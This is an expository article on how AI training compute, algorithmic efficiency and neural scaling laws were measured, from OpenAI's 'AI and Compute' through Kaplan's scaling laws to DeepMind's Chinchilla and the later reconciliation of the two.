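*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Training the paper's model took slightly less compute than training VGG did in 2014, and about one twenty-thousandth as much as training AlphaGo Zero, which appeared four months later. The chart might not have shown a steep rise if it had plotted each year's most influential papers instead of compute-heavy results.

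This weakens the idea that research as a whole was coming to depend on compute, but it is weaker evidence against OpenAI's narrower claim about the most powerful models. The transformer took little compute to invent, but GPT-3, a very large transformer, took more compute to train than AlphaGo Zero.

### Was the trend good news or bad news for AI progress?

OpenAI presented the growth in compute as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018) that the same data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Hernandez and Carey both commented on his draft.

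He argues that people already had a view of how much AI had improved since 2012 when they learned that compute had grown much faster than they thought. Their view of the improvement stayed the same, so each unit of compute must have contributed less to it than they had assumed.

Suppose a test score rose by 36 points over the period. Someone who assumed that compute had followed Moore's law, growing 12-fold, would count about 3.6 doublings and attribute ten points to each. After reading OpenAI's post, the same person would count 18 doublings and attribute two points to each.

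Growth that fast is also hard to sustain. If compute had been a main driver of progress, as OpenAI supposed, then progress should slow fairly soon, at a point where AI is less advanced than people had hoped. Garfinkel thought this was the natural reading because people interpret similar data in other fields this way. Drug companies spend exponentially more on research while the rate of new drugs stays flat, and nobody takes the rising spending as a sign of imminent breakthroughs. He said there might be good reasons to treat AI differently, but someone ought to spell them out.

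Garfinkel sketched one such reason himself. Perhaps some amount of compute, comparable to what the human brain uses, is nearly enough to train a system to do much of what people can do. Faster growth in compute would then mean reaching that amount sooner, even if each doubling had achieved little so far. But he doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for every step, which would require estimating the amount, showing that the trend would last long enough to reach it, and showing that compute was nearly all that was missing.

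A reply from March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, tried to defend this route. It treats capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute is higher than expected, either the algorithms are worse than people thought or the systems are more capable. The reply accepts that Garfinkel's choice, lowering the estimate of the algorithms' quality, is probably the right default. But nobody can measure capability very precisely, so there is some room to raise estimates of it instead.

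The reply then estimates that eighteen years of human thought takes roughly 10^25 operations, assuming the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is one of the lower estimates. That is about a hundred times what AlphaGo Zero used, or two more years of growth at OpenAI's rate. A commenter objected that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution had already produced the brain's design. On that view, AI researchers also need computation to search for a good design, so eighteen years of thought is the wrong comparison.

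Another commenter came closest to identifying the underlying disagreement, which is about how to make forecasts. People who extrapolate from the progress they've seen, and who didn't know how much compute it had taken, should now expect advanced AI later than they did before. The chart should have the opposite effect on anyone who expects advanced AI once compute reaches a certain level. OpenAI's chart can't show which method is better, because it doesn't measure what the systems could do.

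Hernandez leaned toward the threshold view, which is partly why the data had moved him slightly toward expecting more progress. He pointed out that most of the ideas behind AlexNet had been around for ten or twenty years but needed more compute to work. Another tenfold increase might likewise make some other ability possible, such as a tool that suddenly speeds up a branch of biology. This is consistent with Garfinkel's arithmetic, because returns can be poor on average and still come in valuable jumps. But Hernandez admitted he was very uncertain about where the thresholds were, so his argument is a reason to prepare for surprises but can't be used to predict when they will happen.

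Later evidence supports the assumption Garfinkel adopted from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* credits about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to larger scale. A field that gets most of its gains from scale could slow down as he described if compute stops growing.

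## OpenAI's "AI and Efficiency": measuring how algorithms improve

*AI and Compute* did not measure improvements in algorithms. Two years later, OpenAI did so in a blog post, *AI and Efficiency*, and a longer paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown fixed a test score and measured how much training compute it took to reach it. They borrowed this method from older parts of computer science, where programmers judge a sorting algorithm by how many steps it needs for a list of a given length. Neural networks have no such clear measure of a task's difficulty, so researchers usually report a higher score and ignore the compute used. Scores are also hard to compare. Going from 89 to 94 percent accuracy eliminates fewer than half of the remaining errors, while the same five-point gain from 94.99 to 99.99 percent eliminates nearly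 all of them.

### Retraining AlexNet's successors

"AI and Efficiency" measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's score on ImageNet. AlexNet had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent, meaning that the right label was among its five best guesses for that share of the pictures. The researchers trained open-source versions of the later classifiers from scratch and noted how many passes through the data each needed to reach the same accuracy. They then calculated the compute by multiplying the number of passes by the pictures per pass and the operations per picture.

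By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. That is a halving about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made the computation 11 times cheaper. The networks that held the record along the way saved compute in different ways:

| Network | Reduction in compute | Reduction in passes | Reduction in arithmetic per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
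| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 11× | 0.38× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 8.2× | 1.35× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 3.8× | 5.5× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 4.5× | 5.5× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 22× | 2.0× |

GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed far fewer passes. Some well-known networks never held the efficiency record. VGG-11, for example, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but used more compute to reach any given score.

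The exact multiple depends on details of the training. The standard recipe cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, by a factor of ten after 30 passes, and many networks matched AlexNet on the 31st. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the learning rate gradually, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. They left AlexNet on its original schedule, so part of the gain may come from the schedule rather than the newer designs. AlexNet had also nearly finished learning after 62 of its 90 passes. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, but the halving time would have been less than two months longer, so the halving time is less sensitive to this choice than the multiple is.

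### Translation and games

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate might depend on the score they had chosen. They checked a harder one, the level of the 2015 network ResNet-50, and found almost the same halving time. Other tasks showed faster gains:

| Task | Systems compared | Reduction in compute | Time between them | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 level | ResNet-50 and EfficientNet | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
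| English–French translation | Seq2Seq and the transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five and its rerun | 5× | 2–3 months | about a month |

OpenAI's post gives three months for Dota 2 and the paper gives two. Either way, the Go and Dota 2 results are weak evidence of a long-term rate, because in each case one research group was improving its own recent program. Translation is better evidence, since the gain spanned three years and involved competing designs. That gain also came largely from one invention, the transformer, which became important in later arguments about where efficiency gains come from.

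### Effective compute

If researchers have more compute and each operation accomplishes more, the two gains multiply. Hernandez and Brown called the product effective compute: the amount of compute that researchers would have needed to match newer systems by simply making 2012 methods bigger. Using the 300,000-fold growth from *AI and Compute* and the 25-fold efficiency gain that ShuffleNet had reached by 2018, they calculated

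300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million.

Moore's law accounts for about a factor of 7 in the 300,000, which leaves about 43,000 for greater spending and the use of more chips at once:

7 (hardware) × 43,000 (spending and parallel use) × 25 (algorithms) ≈ 7.5 million.

In doublings, that is roughly 3 from hardware, 15 from spending and parallel use, and 5 from algorithms.

Forecasters still multiply gains from algorithms by growth in compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year and efficiency two- to sixfold, which together would mean 10- to 30-fold growth a year.

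Hernandez and Brown called their calculation more speculative than the rest of the paper. The 25 comes from small image classifiers and the 300,000 from AlphaGo Zero, a far larger Go program. Multiplying them assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

### What the method leaves out

The measurements covered only a few tasks, all of which had attracted heavy investment and seen obvious progress. Hernandez and Brown didn't know whether the same techniques would save as much compute on other tasks, such as certain reasoning tasks.

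"AI and Efficiency" also leaves out the efficiency gains that first made a capability possible. Its record starts with AlexNet, so it excludes the ideas that made AlexNet possible. The researchers guessed that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. Nobody would pay for that experiment, so the saving isn't in the data. Mainly for this reason, they thought 44-fold was an underestimate.

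Counting only the final training run can overstate the efficiency gain. The 44-fold figure excludes the compute that EfficientNet's designers spent on architecture search.

### From one target to hundreds of models

OpenAI's planned public tracker of efficiency records lapsed, and most later estimates came from outside the company. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used a statistical model instead of a single accuracy target. They collected published results for image classifiers and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from compute, training data and year. When a newer network did better with the same compute and data, they attributed the difference to better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.6 to 25 months.

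Erdil and Besiroglu thought OpenAI had found slower progress partly because AlexNet's score was an easy target. An old design can reach an easy score with more compute, but might never reach a hard one. They calculated that the halving time drops from 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy to 0.7 months at 88 percent, counting only the network's first guess. But AlexNet gets about 63 percent on that measure, and their halving time at 60 percent is still only about half of OpenAI's, so the choice of target can't be the whole explanation. Their uncertainty interval also includes OpenAI's estimate of 16 months, so there may be little real difference between the two results.

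*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Its equation assumes that the parameters and the data needed for a given loss each shrink by a constant percentage every year. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the two reductions multiply. For example, if the parameters needed halve every 12 months and the data every 24, the compute needed halves every 8 months, because 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8.

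Their actual estimate was also about eight months. Epoch AI, the research group where most of them worked, gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, but the conference version of the paper has a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months. The wider interval corresponds to a gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold each year. Extending the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, though the team cautioned that they hadn't observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

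The researcher Parker Whitfill found a more basic problem. The equation assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the labs with the most compute also have the best algorithms, researchers using the equation can mistake the effects of one for the effects of the other. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

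Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. After allowing for these differences, they estimated that progress shared across developers had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

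### Estimates for recent language models

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe but differ in size, so the comparison shows how much capability extra compute adds by itself. The researchers attributed any further improvement among the leading models to better software. Their central estimate was a sixfold gain each year, but the estimate was fourfold based on one family and twentyfold based on another.

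*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a method closer to OpenAI's. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. The result includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Such lines often rest on very few models. Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 244-million-fold.

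| Estimate | Systems | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers since 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | not given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models up to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
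| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | not given |

Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, a figure that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes. Ho's best guess in 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison, Ho calculated a gain of two to five times a year.

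### A few inventions or many?

Ho's tenfold figure implies that DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found this strange because the two designs aren't that different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small language models with and without the best-known improvements of the period. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (an older kind of network), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

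Then they varied the scale. For a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Removing the refinements that researchers had added to transformers since 2017 barely changed how performance improved with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated the total gain as

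352 (LSTMs to early transformers) × 3.7 (a better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88 percent of the gain.

This makes a yearly rate hard to interpret. A lab that invented nothing new could still record growing efficiency gains over LSTMs by training ever larger transformers. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the efficiency of a series of modern transformers improves by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with plain transformers. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount of compute by current standards, they thought algorithms might have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

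OpenAI's 44-fold result holds despite this criticism because Hernandez and Brown measured it directly at a small scale. The criticism is a bigger problem for effective compute, which multiplies compute by a single factor for algorithmic progress. If an algorithm saves more as models grow, that factor won't be right at every scale.

The evidence for scale dependence has weaknesses. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objected that the main result extrapolates the curves across about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's slope would greatly change the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may instead have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their labs were scaling up. With a fixed budget, they might have found ways to make small training runs more efficient. If Gundlach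 and colleagues are right, a limit on compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too, whereas the alternative explanation makes it more plausible that progress would continue despite the limit.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the leading models' performance. But among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years. So efficiency gains can be large without being the main reason the best models improve.

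### Better algorithms or better data?

Hernandez and Brown trained every classifier on the same images, so better data couldn't contribute to their result. Language-model developers choose their own training text, and most estimates count any improvement in that text as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of the measured gain in language models.

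For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year, well below most estimates for language models. Patel and Han thought careful filtering might matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from messier text. They also argued that much research on model design had helped by making huge training runs possible, a benefit that would not show up in an experiment at this scale.

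Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, complicates the accounting further. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed, just as EfficientNet's figure leaves out the compute used to search for its architecture.

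The disagreement matters for policy. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year when arguing that governments would have to keep lowering compute thresholds. It also matters for forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this feedback, based mainly on the falling cost of running models, with training efficiency as supporting evidence. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of all simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all its other inputs combined.

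## The scaling laws of 2020 as a planning tool

At the start of 2020, OpenAI's Foresight team knew how fast training compute was growing but had no rule for predicting what a larger training run would achieve. That January, two of its physicists, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, and their colleagues supplied part of one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The paper showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and its compute grow. OpenAI used curves of this kind to plan GPT-3 and GPT-4. But the paper's advice on how to spend a compute budget was wrong, and for two years several labs trained models that were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

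Other researchers had already found similar curves. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness and colleagues (2017) measured how errors fell with more training data in vision, language and speech, and repeatedly found power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) objected that nobody could use such results to predict how well a particular model would do, and fitted a formula that included both model size and data. The OpenAI team added compute and asked how best to use a fixed amount of it.

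### The experiments and the fitted laws

The OpenAI team trained transformers ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and the researchers measured loss on pages they had kept out of training.

The team also varied the models' shapes. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers, so a planner could mostly ignore shape and focus on size. The team left the embeddings, the table in which a model looks up a list of numbers for each token, out of its parameter counts. This made the trends cleaner but later proved to be a mistake.

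The team fitted one power law to each ingredient:

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / parameters)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / tokens)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / compute in petaflop/s-days)^0.050

Each law holds only when the other inputs aren't in short supply. The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so the exponents matter more. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6 percent.

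The table applies the compute law, along with the paper's formulas for the best model size and amount of text, to budgets that grow tenfold at each step. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 7% |
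| 10 | 7 billion | 37 billion | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 130 billion | 1.88 | 15% |

(The compute column gives the theoretical minimum, which requires slow training in small batches. The token column assumes the larger batches that the team recommended, which roughly double the compute but finish much sooner.)

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These returns are poor, but the trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. A planner can't use the law to predict what a model with 11 percent less loss can do that its predecessor couldn't. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

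### Why the advice favored larger models

The counting method from *AI and Compute* gives about six operations per parameter for each token, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

On a fixed budget, a lab that doubles the model has to halve the text. To find the best compromise, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss partway through training:

loss = (6.5 × 10^13 / parameters)^0.077 + (2,100 / steps)^0.76

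A step is one update of the parameters. The first term is the loss that a model of this size would reach with unlimited training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early.

For a model with a billion parameters trained for 10,000 steps, the formula gives a loss of 2.35 + 0.31 = 2.66, where the first term depends on the model's size and the second is the penalty for stopping training early. Training for ten times as many steps removes most of that penalty and lowers the loss to 2.40. Using the same extra compute on a model ten times larger lowers the loss more, to 1.97 + 0.31 = 2.28. The penalty shrinks so quickly with further training that most of the remaining loss soon comes from the model's size.

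The best plan increases both model size and the number of training steps. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" calculated that a lab should stop training when the loss is still about 10 percent above the level the model could eventually reach. Researchers usually trained to within about 2 percent of that level. By the paper's calculation, stopping earlier with a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute.

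The best model size grew in proportion to compute^0.73. A tenfold budget therefore buys

5.4 (parameters) × 1.7 (tokens per batch) × 1.07 (steps) ≈ 10.

The slow growth in the number of training steps was convenient for a lab with money to spend on hardware. Many chips can work on one batch at the same time, but the steps have to happen one after another. If the number of steps barely grows, a lab with ten times as many chips can train a larger model in about the same time.

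*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, since the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. The explanation is that larger models learn more from each token, so they need less text to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated where its own laws would fail. If the amount of training text grew as slowly as the paper recommended, the data law would eventually prevent the loss from falling as fast as the compute law predicted. The two laws would conflict at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. The researchers conjectured that models might by then have learned all the reliable information in text. They also admitted that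 they had no solid theory of why any of the laws held.

### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, repeated the exercise on other kinds of data. They added a constant to the formula:

loss = irreducible loss + (constant / compute)^exponent

The irreducible loss is the part that no model can remove, because the data is partly random. Even a perfect model can't always guess the next pixel of a photograph. The rest of the loss is reducible, and it followed a power law in every domain.

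| Data | Irreducible loss | Exponent for compute | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | no estimate | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Models with a billion parameters came close to the lowest possible loss on 8 × 8 images. The researchers couldn't determine that minimum for language, even with data from GPT-3. They also found that enlarging a model could still be worthwhile when its loss was near the minimum. When they adapted their image models to ImageNet classification, larger models kept performing better even after the loss on the original task had nearly stopped falling.

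Larger models did better at mathematics overall, but on problems harder than those in training, they improved only to the extent that they did better on the training problems.

The last column was the most useful for planning. In every row, the best model size grew with roughly the 0.7 power of compute. This agreement supported the advice to use additional compute mostly for larger models, but less strongly than it appeared to, because overlapping groups of OpenAI researchers had produced all the estimates and a flaw in their usual methods could have affected every row.

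### Planning GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI acted on the scaling laws within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, cited the scaling analysis as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical." GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training took roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute. GPT-3 was small for that much compute, since the optimal size under the fitted formula was at least 300 billion parameters.

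Brown and colleagues also tested the compute law by training seven smaller versions of GPT-3, starting at 125 million parameters. The loss stayed close to the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, so a planner who had extended the line in January 2020 would have predicted the loss roughly correctly.

Forecasting mattered more for GPT-4, because training a model that large several times to find the best settings would cost too much. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the developers fitted a power law plus a constant, the form that Henighan's team had used, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without looking at its partial results. They tested it on internal OpenAI code that wasn't in the training data, and GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly what they had predicted.

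This forecast is the most impressive in the history of these measurements, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. The graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Five years earlier, the company had published worked estimates of other labs' training compute. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" also describes successful predictions of some programming scores, but says that certain abilities remained hard to predict.

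### The business case

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. A lab doesn't know in advance how much most research will cost or whether it will work. With a scaling law, it can calculate the cost of reaching a given loss before it buys the chips. If the loss also tracks something valuable, the lab can estimate the return on its investment. Their paper describes "a predictable amount" invested "for a relatively predictable return," and says this makes spending easier to justify inside a large institution.

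The paper's appendix lists other uses developers had for the laws. If a large model's loss is higher than the laws predict, engineers know to look for a bug. If a new design improves small models but not large ones, the lab can drop it and have its researchers work on scaling instead.

Companies can also use a scaling law to decide against a project. The Anthropic researchers asked language models to predict how people would rate films, using a public dataset of a million ratings. The typical error fell from 1.06 stars for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, slightly better than the 0.98 from giving each film its average rating. The best specialized system had an error of 0.82. Extending the trend, the researchers calculated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, over 4,000 times as many as GPT-3. They concluded that probably nobody would build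 a commercial recommendation system this way for several years.

The argument is stronger on costs than on returns. A scaling law estimates how much compute is needed to reach a lower loss, but a company sells products such as translations or computer code, and whether these improve as loss falls has to be shown separately. Ganguli and colleagues accepted this but thought companies would invest anyway, because average performance across many tasks tends to rise as loss falls, even if no one can say which product will benefit.

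The paper supports its argument with a timeline showing that companies in Israel, China, South Korea, the United States and Britain began announcing models similar in size to GPT-3 about a year after OpenAI announced it. The timeline fits the argument, but the announcements could also be explained by GPT-3's success or by the prestige of owning a huge model, which the paper lists as a separate motive.

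Foresight wanted its measurements to help society prepare for advances in AI, and Jack Clark and Danny Hernandez commented on drafts of the 2020 paper. The paper's curves also gave companies a reason to make those advances sooner. The people who explained this in 2022 knew the investment case first-hand, since Anthropic had cited its team's work on scaling laws when it announced its funding.

### Chinchilla

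The first sign of a problem with the scaling laws came from DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae and colleagues (2021) found that their models followed a power law up to 7.1 billion parameters, but on many kinds of text Gopher did noticeably worse than the power law predicted. They thought that either Gopher hadn't trained for long enough or the power law no longer held at that size.

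Three months later, their colleagues showed that Gopher needed more training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of a budget in three ways:

- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best model size grew as compute^0.50.
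- They fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes on each. The loss traced a valley, with models on one side too small and models on the other short of data. The bottom of the valley moved as compute^0.49.
- They fitted a formula to all the results, which gave compute^0.46.

With an exponent of 0.5, parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion. Given ten times the compute, a lab should train a model about 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much text, instead of the 5.4 and 1.9 times implied by the 2020 advice. The gap widens as compute grows, so with a thousand times the compute, the model should be 155 times larger under the 2020 advice and 32 times larger under the 2022 advice.

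The third method produced a formula that researchers still use:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

The 1.69 estimates the irreducible loss of the text. The other terms are penalties for having a limited model and limited data. DeepMind tested the theory by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had only 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting both models into the formula, with unrounded exponents, shows where Gopher went wrong:

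| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.921 |

Gopher's limited training data added four times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Chinchilla was smaller but trained on more data, which lowered its loss by more than the smaller size raised it. Its total loss is only about 2 percent lower than Gopher's, but the part of the loss that training can remove is 17 percent lower.

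Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test. On the knowledge test MMLU, it answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly to Gopher's 60.0 percent, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 percent. It also needed only about a quarter of the computation to run, because it was a quarter of the size.

The comparison was imperfect because Hoffmann and colleagues had also switched to a training algorithm that did better in their smaller tests, and they had only two comparable runs at this scale. Still, they had predicted the result from small-scale experiments before training Chinchilla, and the better algorithm alone was unlikely to make up for having three-quarters fewer parameters.

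Other labs had made the same mistake as DeepMind:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

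Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. By that rule, a model of GPT-3's size needed about 3.5 trillion tokens. Ho and colleagues compared the compute that the 2020 laws and Chinchilla's laws required for the same loss. Chinchilla's laws reduced it by a factor of 1.75 for models of GPT-2's scale and about 4 for Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. An official who had used the 2020 laws to estimate when a lab could reach a given loss would therefore have predicted too late a date.

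### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which engineers normally lower as training goes on. The OpenAI team had planned nearly every run to last about 130 billion tokens and had lowered the rate on that schedule. After 10 billion tokens the rate had hardly fallen, so a model judged at that point looked worse than it would have in a run planned for that length. The explanation was plausible and stood for two years.

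Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested it with more than 900 training runs. They first copied OpenAI's methods and got nearly the same answer, then changed one thing at a time:

| Method | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's methods | 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
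| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.52 |

(The starting point is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI's raw estimate was 0.88. The team reduced it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size after the fact.)

The biggest change came from counting the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction for each possible token. OpenAI had left this layer out of its compute count, which omits about 10 percent of the arithmetic in a large model and about 90 percent in the smallest models.

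The warmup is the opening stretch of training, when engineers gradually raise the learning rate. OpenAI used the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models should have finished training before the warmup ended, so they were trained on more text than they needed. This inflated their data requirement and made the requirement seem to grow more slowly with compute than it really did. The batches were also too big for small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

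DeepMind was right about the exponent, but its explanation for why OpenAI had missed it, the learning-rate schedule, was mostly wrong. Adjusting the schedule barely changed the result, and the exponent in the final row roughly matches Chinchilla's without any lowering of the learning rate.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion. They started from the Chinchilla formula, recalculated it without the embeddings, and simulated models of the sizes OpenAI had used. The resulting exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and analyzed the same runs both ways. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

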